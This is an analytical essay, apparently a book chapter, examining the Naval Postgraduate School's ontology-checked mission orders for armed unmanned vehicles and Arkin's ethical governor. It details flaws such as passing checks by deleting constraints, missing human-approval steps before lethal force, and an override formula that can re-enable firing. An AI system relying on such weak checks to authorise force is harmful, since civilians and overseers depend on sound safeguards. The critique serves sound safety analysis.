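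2. By V4, the submarine can identify Constraint 5 if one of its features can test it. The navigation unit measures position, the gauge measures depth, and the sonar measures the seabed. None of them detects ships, so nobody has entered a canTest statement that links any of them to Constraint 5.
3. By M6, the submarine cannot perform the mission without being able to identify Constraint 5. The check rejects the order for this submarine.

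The same order might pass the check with another vehicle. The planner could also fit the submarine with a listening sonar and enter statements that the submarine has this sonar and that the sonar can test Constraint 5. V4 would then supply the missing ability.

A planner in a hurry could more easily pass the check by deleting Constraint 5. The ontology allows a mission to have no constraints, and if someone deletes all six, M6 holds automatically because the submarine has nothing left to identify. The check compares a vehicle with the limits in its order, but it doesn't test whether the order has enough limits.

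### Why missing information may not count as an error

The submarine's rejection depends on treating a missing statement as a "no", just as people assume there is no train at 14:10 if the timetable doesn't list one. The Web Ontology Language instead makes the open-world assumption, which treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false. This makes sense on the web, where no single page holds all the facts, but it is awkward for a safety check because missing information should stop the launch.

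If a planner enters "this submarine can perform this mission", a reasoner that applies M6 infers that the submarine can identify Constraint 5, even if the submarine has no sensor for ships. The rule should require evidence of this ability, but the reasoner infers it from the planner's claim. It finds a contradiction only if someone also enters that the submarine *cannot* identify Constraint 5, and few people would think to list everything a submarine can't do.

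Other rules have the same problem. An early version of the rule on constraints, read literally, required every mission to have at least one. Given an order with none, a reasoner would have inferred that a constraint exists but has not been entered yet, instead of reporting an error. The rules also allow a mission only one start. If a planner enters both Goal 1 and Goal 2 as the start, the reasoner infers that they are the same goal unless someone has declared them different, because two names in this language can refer to the same thing.

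The researchers know about the assumption and partly work around it. They enter an order's goals and links and have the reasoner check whether these meet the definition of a mission, rather than declaring the order a mission and waiting for an error. If the planner has forgotten the starting goal, the reasoner fails to classify the order as a mission, and somebody can notice.

This does not solve the problem with M6 and M7, the two rules that tie an order to a particular vehicle. The Web Ontology Language can express them in the direction the table gives, from "can perform" to "can identify" or "has the capability". It has no general way to express the reverse, which would let a reasoner work out from a vehicle's sensors and other equipment that it may take a mission. The researchers left this for further study, and in September 2020 Brutzman marked both rules "Cannot be expressed in DL"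 (description logic, the family to which the language belongs).

### Who vouches for the sensor

Even with a strict reading of missing statements, the check is only as reliable as the statements people enter. When the planner enters that the new sonar can test Constraint 5, the ontology does not check this against trial results. The sonar might detect a tanker's engines at 5,000 metres but miss a yacht under sail at 500. The planner might have copied the statement from a brochure, or from another submarine with an older version of the software.

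The statement is also either true or false, whereas detection is a matter of probability. Suppose the sonar detects 95 per cent of the vessels that come within 5,000 metres, independently of one another, and 20 vessels do so during a mission. The chance that the submarine detects all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. "Can identify" doesn't distinguish between these probabilities. One of the group's AVCL search orders specifies a detection probability of 0.8 for the objects that the submarine is looking for, but the ontology's rules contain no similar figure for the ships it must avoid.

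The researchers argue that nobody can enter these statements without code that the vehicle can run, because each goal and constraint in the ontology is supposed to stand for such code. But the ontology refers to the code only by a label, and the reasoner never runs it, so the label could point to a faulty program or to nothing.

A better safeguard would be to test the vehicle before anyone may enter a canTest statement. Brutzman and colleagues recommend a "qualification card" for unmanned vehicles, like the ones sailors complete before they may stand a watch. Testers would try to make a vehicle break its constraints and would keep the results for each version of its hardware and software. A canTest statement could then refer to that record, and a software update would cancel the statement until someone repeated the tests. In 2020 this was still a proposal. Their report also left to future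 work a more precise description of vehicles, their features and constraints, although M6 and V4 depend on those concepts.

### Asking the order questions

Queries complement the reasoner because they can treat a missing statement as a "no". The researchers use SPARQL, a language for searching such statements much like a database. A planner could search for every mission constraint that the vehicle has no recorded ability to identify. For the submarine without a ship detector, the query would return Constraint 5. An empty result would mean that someone has stated that the vehicle can identify every constraint.

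The group has not listed that query. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project's website, lists three queries for missions, which the researchers ran on five versions of their test missions. The first lists every goal with its description and its arrows, so a person can compare them with the chart. The second finds the starting goal. The third finds goals that follow themselves. This makes up for the missing rule G7, but only if a reasoner has first worked out which goals follow which. The third query also finds loops that the planner wanted, such as the one in the lifeboat mission, so a person has to sort these from the mistakes.

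The website describes checking that "necessary ethical constraints are indeed present" as a task for future queries. Such a query could, for example, list every Attack goal without a permission requirement. This would expose cases where a planner deleted a constraint to get an order through. It would not show whether the remaining constraints are adequate, so an order with a five-metre safety zone around a hospital would pass a query that only checks whether a safety zone exists.

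### Rehearsal by people and programs

Conversion programs now automatically turn an AVCL order into test programs for rehearsal in Prolog and Lisp, another programming language. In August 2020, Brutzman and colleagues still listed automatically testing every branch in every mission as future work. That December, Jon Cefalu of Neurobinder demonstrated a Python program that runs through all the variations of a mission and detects loops, according to the Naval Postgraduate School.

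Cefalu also connected one of the missions to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. With very little set-up, the game supplied events for the mission to respond to, some of them outlandish. Invented events can show the planner situations that the chart leaves out, which running through every branch cannot do, but they don't guarantee that the important situations have come up.

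These tests check translated copies of the order. The reasoner examines a set of statements, the tester runs a Lisp, Prolog or Python program, and the vehicle may run yet another translation. If one conversion program swaps two arrows, the order can pass its check in one form and work incorrectly in another. The researchers log all conversions, queries and answers, and can repeat the whole series automatically after each change. This shows when a result has changed, but someone still has to establish that the original result was correct.

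### Simulation in the AUV Workbench

The group's AUV Workbench is a free program that simulates the movements of underwater, surface and air vehicles. It models the forces on a submarine moving and turning in all directions, and it can rehearse a mission, control one in real time or replay a recorded one. In one published run, the simulated submarine planned a route around several forbidden areas, reached its search area and covered it.

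Simulation can expose a conflict that reading the order would not. Suppose the submarine must stay at least 1,000 metres from a shipping lane, and one leg of its search runs 1,010 metres from the lane. At the end of the leg, the submarine needs 15 metres to turn, and the current carries it another 20 metres towards the lane. It would come within 975 metres, so its run-time check would break off the search at that corner. The order is consistent and the submarine can identify the constraint, but the plan will fail every time the current runs that way. A planner who sees this in simulation can move the search area before launch.

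The simulation contains only what its programmers have put into it. If they assume that the sonar detects every ship at 5,000 metres, the simulated submarine will avoid every ship, and the planner's unproven statement will look like a test result. Recordings from real sonars would help, as would trials against a boat that the testers have hidden from the operators.

The Workbench was also out of date. In 2020 it supported version 2 of AVCL, while the researchers wrote their new missions in version 3, which they designed for missions with several participants. In March of that year, Brutzman and colleagues marked their example simulation "update in progress". The August report shows the layouts of four missions in the Workbench, but still lists version 3 support and a display of the missions being carried out as future improvements.

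### What only a person can approve

According to the 2018 journal paper, the ontology can confirm that orders contain "no logical or legal contradictions". The claim about legal contradictions goes too far. The ontology has concepts for goals, constraints and vehicles, but none for civilians, military objectives or excessive harm, so the order to attack every vessel in the harbour would pass. It can't find a contradiction between an order and the law of armed conflict, because all it contains of that law is the constraints that a planner has already derived from it.

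Brutzman and colleagues rely on human planners to translate the rules of engagement into safe zones, permission requirements, time-outs and criteria for success, and on commanders to confirm that nothing is missing. The researchers compare this to an audit. The officer who reviews an order should be able to say "yes I understand and approve this human-robot mission" or, equivalently, that their own team could carry it out. If the officer can't, the order probably needs rewriting.

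This is a sensible test of clarity. The two statements are not really equivalent, though, because a human team fills gaps in its orders, like the lieutenant who finds a school bus beside the radar. An officer who imagines such a team may approve an order that is safe only if people carry it out. It would be safer to ask what the vehicle will do if it follows the order to the letter and its sensors are wrong, and to have somebody other than the author answer. Authors easily overlook their own mistakes, as the researchers did when they approved the wrong arrow in 2012.

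Whether an order is wise depends on even more facts outside the order, such as how old the harbour photographs are and whether a crewed boat could do the job with less risk to bystanders.

### The project since 2020

The 2020 report came from a joint project with the arms manufacturer Raytheon, which funded the work and supplied one of the report's three authors. In 2021 Brutzman and colleagues wrote that the ontology had been demonstrated in tests and simulation and that they were "building to perform field experimentation". In a briefing that December they presented methods for collecting and replaying data from unmanned vehicles and proposed turning the school's field experiments into a test range for all the US armed services and their allies.

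In March 2022 the researchers and colleagues from Raytheon presented papers at a symposium on measuring ethical reasoning in AI. According to one abstract, the ontology supports "queried proofs of ethical correctness" and ensures that missions comply with ethical constraints. The three mission queries on the project's website prove much less, because they check only the order and structure of the goals.

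The symposium is the newest dated entry on the website, which lists no field trial of a vehicle under constrained orders. Of the work listed there, Cefalu's program comes closest to use by outsiders. As of 2026, the project's public evidence therefore still comes from logic, rehearsal and simulation. The missions, rules and queries are public, as is the code, which is in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*. An outside team could add the missing query for M6, apply it to a submarine with no ship detector, and see whether the order fails.

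## Pirate boats and a false signal from a hospital ship

The search-and-sample mission has five goals and no weapons. In a 2020 report funded by Raytheon, Brutzman and colleagues designed four harder missions as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones. In the first, a drone or unmanned boat finds a sailor who has fallen overboard and stays close until rescuers arrive. In the second, a vehicle follows a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. In the third, an armed vehicle defends a merchant ship against pirates. In the fourth, a swarm of armed robots guards friendly ships, and an enemy plants transmitters on a hospital ship so that it sounds like a warship.

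### The pirate mission

In *PiratesSeizingMerchantDefense.xml*, Brutzman (2019) wrote the orders for the pirate mission as a chart of 49 steps. The shortest route from launch to attack takes 28 of them.

| Phase | What the vehicle does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Goes to the merchant ship's estimated position, finds the ship and reports | Gives guidance if the vehicle can't find the ship |
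| Tracking | Follows the ship from beyond the range of small arms | Sends a new task, which starts the warning phase |
| Warning | Photographs the boats and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, then warns them by loudspeaker, light, siren, smoke and radio | Approves the classifications before the warnings begin; may later order a warning shot |
| Attack | Fires on the boats if the pirates attack, and returns to tracking if they retreat | Nothing further before the first shot |

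Brutzman and colleagues write that a commander must confirm the boats' identity and order lethal force before the vehicle uses it. The file contains only the first safeguard. Several later steps have the description "Lethal force is authorized", but no step makes the vehicle wait for an order to fire. It attacks when its software reports that the pirates are attacking. In the diagrams by Brutzman and McGhee, a label next to the identity check makes it the condition for lethal force, so a single approval both confirms who the boats belong to and permits lethal force. A commander might be certain that three boats belong to pirates and still want to hold fire because there are hostages on board. The law might also require the commander to hold fire, since operations against pirates generally count as law enforcement, in which lethal force is a last resort to protect life.

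The approval can also be old by the time the vehicle fires, because it comes at step 16 and the attack at step 28. One of the steps in between has a duration of 100 minutes and the others have none. The attack command names no targets, so it doesn't limit the attack to the boats that the commander approved. A fishing boat that came to help, or a life raft from the merchant ship, could be among the boats by then.

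After the first attack, the vehicle checks whether a new task has arrived. If none has, it goes back to watching the pirates. If its software then reports another attack, it fires again without a new approval. Brutzman wrote a step at which people monitoring the attack can interrupt it, but no arrow in the file leads to that step.

Approval has to reach the vehicle by radio. If the link fails at the identity check, the vehicle either resumes tracking or goes home, so it can't attack. This is a safeguard, but it also lets pirates board the ship undisturbed if they jam the link. For such cases, Brutzman and colleagues allow a commander to authorise force in advance and store the authorisation in the vehicle. The commander would then be deciding before anyone had seen the boats. Without communication, people can keep control in this mission only by giving up either the attack or an up-to-date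 judgement.

### Mistakes in the pirate orders

Before it classifies the boats, the vehicle contacts the commander to "Confirm Mission Authorities", which should establish what force it may use. This step has no failure arrow, so a vehicle that fails to confirm its authority continues by default. The Naval Postgraduate School's conversion software prints a warning when it fills in a missing arrow this way, so a planner can notice the omission.

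The warning shot is more dangerous because its title is "Fire Warning Shot" but its command is "Attack". The command and its title, "Attack pirate boats", are the same as in the attack itself. Software that reads the command could therefore sink the boats when a person reading "Fire Warning Shot" would expect a shot across the bow.

The area limit is also wrong. The operating area is a single point at latitude 36.62 and longitude 121.506, and a note beside it gives a position in Monterey, California, where the school is. The longitude lacks the minus sign that normally marks west, so the point lies in the Yellow Sea, off the coast of China.

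These are draft orders with reminders to finish them later, and nobody has reported loading them into an armed vehicle. Still, all the entries would pass a syntax check. An officer would find the last two mistakes within minutes by comparing each command with its title and plotting the coordinates on a map.

### Two responses to the hospital ship

In the last mission, enemy agents watch a harbour or anchorage, slip aboard the hospital ship and attach transmitters to its upper decks. They retreat to a safe distance, switch on the false signals and wait for the defenders to attack their own side.

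The swarm has two alternative sets of orders. Under both, operators set the signal strength that counts as a threat and activate the swarm, which moves towards the source when it receives a signal above the threshold. Under the first set, it attacks at once. Under the second, it classifies the ship and asks a person to confirm the counterattack. The person refuses, so the swarm leaves the ship alone, and all defence forces begin to search for the intruders.

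Brutzman and McGhee's diagram of the immediate attack has two outcomes. The attack succeeds if the swarm stops or sinks a terrorist boat, and fails if the swarm damages or sinks the hospital ship. But the diagram relies on the swarm to report which outcome occurred, and a swarm that can't tell the two vessels apart would presumably report success in both cases, because it has hit the source of the signal.

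### Whether the contrast is a finding

The second set of orders spares the hospital ship because the researchers wrote it to do so. Brutzman (2020) states this result in the description at the top of *HospitalShipEmDecoy3.Defender.EthicalControlOODA.xml*, writing that the constraints prevent the mistaken counterattack and so improve defence. The scenario assumes that the identification works and that the person gives the right answer.

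Let p be the probability that the software classifies the hospital ship as hostile, and q the probability that the person then approves the attack. The swarm attacks the ship with probability p × q. The scenario in effect sets this product to zero, but if p were 0.2 and q were 0.3, the swarm would attack in 6 per cent of cases. The researchers measured neither number, and q could be large if the person tends to accept the software's classification.

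The project's own test program can't distinguish between the two sets of orders because it counts routes through the chart regardless of whether they end with a sunken hospital ship. It found 93 paths and no infinite loops in each set, according to a log from the Naval Postgraduate School.

According to the diagrams, the second version also defends faster. The search for the intruders may start sooner if the swarm isn't busy attacking a friendly ship. But in a real attack, the extra identification and approval take time, and the mission has no timed comparison of the two versions. A fair test would mix false signals with real attacks, use operators who don't know which is which, and count both the friendly ships hit and the attackers missed.

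Brutzman and colleagues support the scenario with the bombing of USS Cole in 2000, when al-Qaeda attackers brought a boat full of explosives up to the American destroyer in Yemen. In that case a hostile boat looked harmless, the reverse of the deception in the scenario. According to the report, the crew's rules of engagement hindered their response. Careful identification protects hospital ships but can leave a warship exposed to this kind of attack.

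A simpler restriction, a no-fire area around the hospital ship, would also have saved it. The defenders know where the ship is, so they could set this limit, and the swarm could not attack the ship even if the software and the person both made a mistake. However, a real attacker could shelter beside the ship.

The scenario is still a useful design lesson because it shows why a single signal that an enemy can imitate should not be enough to trigger an attack. It also shows that the command language can express the extra steps, but it is not evidence that those steps work.

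The demonstrations were also modest. By the time of the 2020 report, the researchers had stepped through a simulated sailor-overboard mission with a person at the keyboard. They wrote that demonstrations of the method were "now needed for all missions", but also that completing the set of missions had shown the method was logically sound. In slides from September 2020, Brutzman still listed completing the missions as a next step that was "expected to" show this. None of the work was a trial with an armed vehicle.

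### Four levels of qualification

From the four missions, Brutzman and colleagues derived a scale for approving vehicles. By "lifesaving force" they mean rescue work.

| Level | What the vehicle qualifies to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Apply lifesaving force in close coordination with the commander | Sailor overboard |
| 2. Intermediate | Apply lifesaving force far from the commander | Search and rescue |
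| 3. Advanced | Apply lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout | Counter-piracy |
| 4. Operational standard | Do the same where enemies interfere and deceive, with a person confirming identities and authorising lethal force | Protecting a fleet |

The levels rank missions by difficulty but don't include a pass mark. A navy would still have to decide how many trials a vehicle must complete and how many wrong identifications it may make.

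Level 3 is the weakest point of the scale because it allows a vehicle to carry weapons before anyone has tested it against deception. The researchers acknowledge that their pirate scenario leaves out jamming and false signals. Real pirates might use either, since they could do so with a cheap transmitter. It would be safer to require the Level 4 tests for every vehicle that can kill.

### Missions that need loops

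The group's original design banned loops from the top level so that testers could go through every path. But a vehicle that guards a ship has to keep tracking it until something changes. Brutzman's slides give "Looping is necessary" as a lesson from the pirate mission.

Brutzman and McGhee try to reconcile the two with a note on the pirate diagram that reads "algorithm restart, not unbounded looping", much like the note on their lifeboat chart. Human controllers can choose the next task, but if no new task arrives, the vehicle returns to the first tracking step, so the tracking loop in the file continues without any human action.

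The file limits the time for some steps but not the number of rounds. Four of the five tracking steps are set to 6,000 seconds each, a total of 6 hours and 40 minutes per round. The fifth, a patrol that continues until further orders, has no set duration. Brutzman also wrote steps for low fuel, but no arrow leads to them, just as none leads to the chance to interrupt an attack. The loop lasts until the tank is empty unless the vehicle's software reports low fuel as an exception, which would send the vehicle home.

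The stopping conditions listed in the 2020 report would be a better solution, but Brutzman and colleagues left adding them to the command language for future work. Until they are added, a single deadline for the whole mission would limit how long any loop could run.

The test log shows what the loops cost.

| Mission | Paths tested | Paths with an infinite loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | 63 | 9 |
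| Lifeboat | 1,363 | 49 |
| Pirates | 2,000, then stopped | 385 |
| Hospital ship, immediate attack | 93 | 0 |
| Hospital ship, identification and approval | 93 | 0 |

All nine loops in the sailor mission occur because the drone's orders send it back to meet the sailor if it fails to return for recovery. A ship may already have picked the sailor up by then.

The program stopped testing the pirate mission at a preset limit of 2,000 paths and listed it as not exhaustively tested. Working backwards through the arrows, as for the five-goal mission, and counting paths as the program does gives a total of about 38 million, so the program had covered about one path in 19,000. The entire test run took three seconds. At the same speed, a computer could finish the pirate mission in roughly eight hours, but there would be too many results for any commander to read.

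Even a complete run would miss changes between one round of steps and the next. The program ends a path as soon as a step repeats, on the assumption that the second round will be like the first. The second round follows the same arrows, but by then the vehicle has less fuel and ammunition and the commander's approval is older, and the chart records none of these changes.

Reading the arrows is much more practical. The pirate mission has 46 steps with outgoing arrows, each with three possible replies, so there are 138 arrows to check. A careful officer could check them in an afternoon and would find the missing failure arrow and the steps the mission can never reach.

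### Who answers for the attack

Brutzman and colleagues want authorised people to remain accountable for everything the vehicle does. They argue that operators can understand a mission's outcome, and therefore control it, if they understand its overall flow, if both people and vehicles can read the orders, and if the orders consist entirely of behaviours and constraints that people trust. The group's checks of the orders, including the one that uses the ontology, are meant to ensure these conditions are met. A commander who approves such an order knows what it permits and can fairly answer for the result.

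The order would carry a digital signature to prove who issued it, and a shared record of messages would be kept to show that none is missing. If an enemy captured a drone, made it attack a neutral ship and blamed a rogue commander, the records could show that the commander never gave that order. The message record was still a proposal in 2020, and outsiders would need some reason to trust a record that the accused navy helps keep.

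The philosopher Robert Sparrow was much more pessimistic in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be blamed for the deaths in it. If a highly autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, the candidates for blame are the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and they built it to make choices they could not predict. The commander's orders influenced what it did but did not determine it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

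The Naval Postgraduate School design is in effect a reply to this argument, because it removes much of the autonomy that creates the problem. The vehicle does not choose its goals or their order. An officer who releases it is in much the same position as one who fires a guided missile, and few people doubt that officers are responsible for the missiles they fire.

The reply works for the chart, but the software below the chart still determines which arrow the vehicle follows. Suppose a frightened fishing crew races towards the merchant ship for help and the software reports a pirate attack. The commander approved the chart and the identities, but did not judge that this boat was attacking. Sparrow's question then arises again about the software's report.

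One answer is that commanders can take responsibility for a risk if they know how large it is, as an artillery officer does for the occasional stray shell. The pirate orders require a detection probability of only 0.5 in the search for the merchant ship and give no error rate for recognising an attack. Trials for the qualification levels could provide that error rate.

The commander's signature does not settle who was at fault either. If the vehicle sank a boat at the step called "Fire Warning Shot", investigators would trace the signature to the commander, although a planner had put the wrong command there and testers had missed it. Blaming the commander alone would be fair only if a careful officer could have found the mistake in the time available. It is reasonable to expect an officer to find it in a chart with 15 arrows, but finding it in a chart with 138 is much harder when pirates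 are already closing in on a ship.

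## The ethical governor: checking each attack as it arises

In the pirate mission, the vehicle opens fire when its software reports an attack, twelve steps after a person last approved anything. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the ethical governor with colleagues to add a check just before weapons are fired. The governor is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. It tests every proposed attack and blocks those that fail. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed.

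In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report to the US Army Research Office on a three-year project, Arkin (2009) calls the result an artificial "conscience". The governor is one of its four parts. The other three are behaviours designed to stay within ethical limits, a mechanism that uses a model of guilt to change the vehicle's conduct after a wrongful act, and an adviser that tells operators what they are taking responsibility for.

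### The rule for permission to fire

The governor starts by gathering evidence. The sensors give each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty λ. The staff set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ is below τ, the target doesn't count as identified, and the vehicle may manoeuvre for a better look. For each proposed attack, the governor combines the class and certainty with the map, the planned shot and any intelligence that arrives by radio to produce new statements such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility".

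The governor then applies two kinds of rule. Prohibitions from the law of armed conflict stay in a permanent store, which only two people acting together may change. The rules of engagement for the mission go into a temporary store, and these can be prohibitions or obligations. Each rule has a description for people and a logical form for the software. The ban on attacking cultural sites, for example, applies when "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true.

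In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that an autonomous vehicle should attack only when its orders contain an obligation to do so, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", even if the law would permit more. It therefore may not attack a lawful target that nobody has listed.

In symbols, the governor's permission to fire, P, is

P = A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

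where ∨ means "or" and

- A means that the vehicle has authority to use lethal force.
- N means that there is a military need for the attack.
- R means that a person has accepted responsibility.
- D means that the target is identified with enough certainty.
- F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions, each true if the attack would break it.
- O₁ to Oₙ are the obligations, each true if it calls for this attack.

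A single true prohibition blocks the attack, and a single true obligation is enough to call for it. If no obligations are listed, P is always false and the vehicle never fires, whereas if no prohibitions are listed, that check on attacks is gone. A missing fact has the same effect as a missing prohibition, because the hospital prohibition is false when the hospital is not on the map. A safer rule would require positive evidence, such as a map updated that day that shows no protected site near the target.

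### Fighters in a cemetery

The Georgia Tech group tested the governor on a simulated drone in MissionLab, its software for planning robot missions. The drone was allowed to attack only inside two kill zones. The drone's main software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

In one scenario, the drone finds a gathering of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. Arkin and colleagues based this on a news report of September 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. A, N, R and D are all true, and the fighters are on the list of targets, so an obligation is also true. The attack is within the mission's boundaries and away from any hospital, so F₁ and F₃ are false. But the map marks the cemetery as a cultural landmark, which makes F₂ true. This makes the bracket F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ F₃ true, so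 its negation and P are both false. The governor blocks the attack and reports which prohibition was responsible, and the drone resumes its mission.

If a planner had left the cemetery off the map, F₂ would have been false and P true, even with the same fighters and graves.

### Choosing the weapon and where to release it

Once P is true, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to civilians within a limit. The limit depends on how important the target is, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the staff set. At 1, the attack must not cause any civilian harm. The limit rises to low harm at 2, medium harm at 3 and 4, and high harm at 5.

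The group invented these limits, as well as the figures for the weapons, of which these three are examples.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a convoy of two to four vehicles | Distance within which civilians may come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.3 metres |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 6 metres |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 610 metres |

In another scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The importance is 2. The governor tries release positions for the bomb and rejects those that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It chooses one that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi.

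The governor keeps the two buildings outside the circle of structural damage, which has a radius of only about 150 metres, but the invented figures put civilians at risk up to 610 metres away. It also never tries the Hellfire, because the published procedure starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable. If each of the drone's four Hellfires had an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would raise the chance to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, probably without damaging the taxi. The legal duty to take precautions extends to the choice of weapon, so a commander would at least have to consider the missiles.

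The person who entered the 2 effectively made the decision about the taxi, since a 1 would have ruled out the attack. It is good that a human sets this number, but they set it before anyone knew there would be a taxi.

### What the simulation took as given

The group itself supplied the facts that are hardest to establish. It called accurate target identification "a major assumption" of the research and had yet to settle how the governor would weigh conflicting evidence. The map already showed the cemetery and the hospital, and someone had also entered the importance of the targets and the damage each weapon would do.

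The scenarios therefore show that the program applies its rules correctly when the information it receives is true. They don't test whether a drone can distinguish fighters from mourners or detect that a fighter is surrendering. The governor's procedure includes a request for friendly forces to take surrendered and wounded people prisoner, but this works only if the sensors recognise them.

Arkin did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design, and told the journalist Hyman that researchers on such projects get "little or no feedback". In a later interview with Robohub, a robotics website, Arkin described an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

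### Advice to the operator, and overrides

The adviser takes the operator through five steps before the mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military number and the date of their last training, which a server verifies.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program shows the obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts each.
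4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

This is meant to make clear who is responsible for an attack, but a user can click to accept a text without reading it, as with the terms of a website. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions, and the program displayed the right duties and bans. Arkin and colleagues left it to further experiments to test whether the advice makes users obey the law more closely.

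Operators can override the governor during the mission. One person can stop an attack immediately. To permit an attack that the governor has blocked, two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior, must read which rules they may be breaking and then each send a code. The system then notifies lawyers in the US military and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits blocked attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

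The design uses one override both to permit an attack the governor forbids and to stop one it permits, and combines it with the governor's permission through an "exclusive or". If G is the governor's permission and V the override, the weapon can fire when exactly one of them is true. This is dangerous because a change in G can reverse the effect of the override. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator stops it, so G and V are both true and the weapon is off. The convoy then drives up to a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. G is now false while V is still true, so the formula turns the weapon on. The two-person procedure ought to prevent this, but the formula doesn't. Two separate switches would be safer. With W for the two-person permission and S for the stop, the weapon could fire only if (G ∨ W) ∧ ¬S is true, so it would stay off as long as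 S was true.

### A convoy drives into hospital grounds

Suppose a drone has orders to attack an enemy convoy on a country road, and after launch the convoy turns into hospital grounds. Under the Naval Postgraduate School's design, the attack goal has a constraint against firing near the hospital, so the drone follows the constraint arrow to the next goal. With a governor on board, the software proposes the attack and the governor blocks it. Under either design, the drone holds fire if the map shows the hospital and the drone has the convoy's location.

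| | Flow-chart order | Ethical governor |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to know | The positions of the convoy and the hospital, and a safe distance that the planner has worked out | The same positions, the certainty of identification, the target's importance and the damage radius of each weapon |
| Who has to remember the hospital rule | The planner of this mission | The author of the permanent prohibitions |
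| What the drone does next | Whatever the arrow prescribes | Resumes its mission or makes a new plan |
| If the convoy leaves the grounds | Attacks only if the chart leads back to the attack | Considers the attack again as soon as the software proposes it |
| What people can check before launch | Every arrow, and whether the constraint is there | Every rule, but not every new plan |

An advantage of the governor is that it stores the rules permanently, so a tired planner can't forget to add the law on hospitals. The drawback is that nobody has read in advance what the drone will do after it holds fire. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, treat plans that people can understand as a condition of responsibility.

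The Naval Postgraduate School researchers distrust logical inference on board an armed vehicle, but the governor's logic is simple enough to test. Its prototype uses a fixed number of true-or-false statements. Any one prohibition is enough to block an attack, so a tester can switch on each one alone and confirm that P becomes false, which takes one test per prohibition.

No such test covers the statements themselves, and both drones will attack a convoy parked outside a clinic that is missing from the map. A radio message could warn either drone, unless the enemy is jamming the link.

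The two designs could work together. A governor at the tactical level could supply the reply "constraint", and the chart would then prescribe a next step that an officer had approved.

### Can the law be written as rules?

Some legal limits on attacks can be written as simple rules for a machine. A mission boundary is a line on a map, and so is the edge of a hospital's grounds. Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". But the hospital rule is less simple than it looks. The version in the tests says that civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked, a phrase taken from the Fourth Geneva Convention. The convention's next article ends that protection if the enemy uses the hospital for harmful acts and ignores a warning. Leaving out this exception is a sensible choice for a machine, because a mistake would then mean missing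 a target rather than killing patients.

Proportionality is much harder to encode because "excessive" harm has no unit of measurement. A scale with five levels of importance and four of harm makes it computable, but only after someone has decided how many civilian deaths count as "low". In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists "daunting problems remaining", the first of which is translating international law into a form that machines can use.

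Target recognition is on the same list, and I think it is the more serious gap. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 of them belong to the enemy. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of enemy vehicles, and mistakes only 2 per cent of civilian ones for the enemy, will pick out about 9 or 10 enemy vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. About two thirds of the vehicles it identifies as enemy are civilian. If it assigns them all high confidence, D is true for all of them, and no prohibition stops an attack on them away from protected sites.

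Arkin expects machines to do better than soldiers eventually, partly because of better sensors and partly because a machine has no need to defend itself. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't stop, whereas a robot can wait and risk destruction. Arkin also mentions the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, perhaps in part because the crew fitted new information to what they already believed. The self-defence argument is the strongest of these because it requires no future invention, though commanders must be willing to lose an expensive robot. Arkin and colleagues also concede that there is no guarantee anyone will build robots this way.

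### A filter and a judgement

A governor can reject an attack, but it can't detect that the attack is pointless or that the rules have missed something. Soldiers who are allowed to shoot may still decide not to, whereas a drone under this design fires when an obligation applies and nothing forbids it, unless an operator intervenes.

Arkin replies that human judgement in war is often bad, and that a machine need only be better, not perfect. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said that they had mistreated civilians, for example by kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Some 45 per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had killed or injured an innocent civilian. These figures don't measure how often troops attack the wrong target, which a comparison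 with an armed drone would require. An attack drone is also more likely to replace a pilot than an angry soldier at a checkpoint.

The governor might even make human judgement worse. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing risk to be that commanders use such systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility to judge. The governor offers such a pretext because it has "ethical" in its name and displays permission to fire on a screen.

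### Lucas's alternative to machine morality

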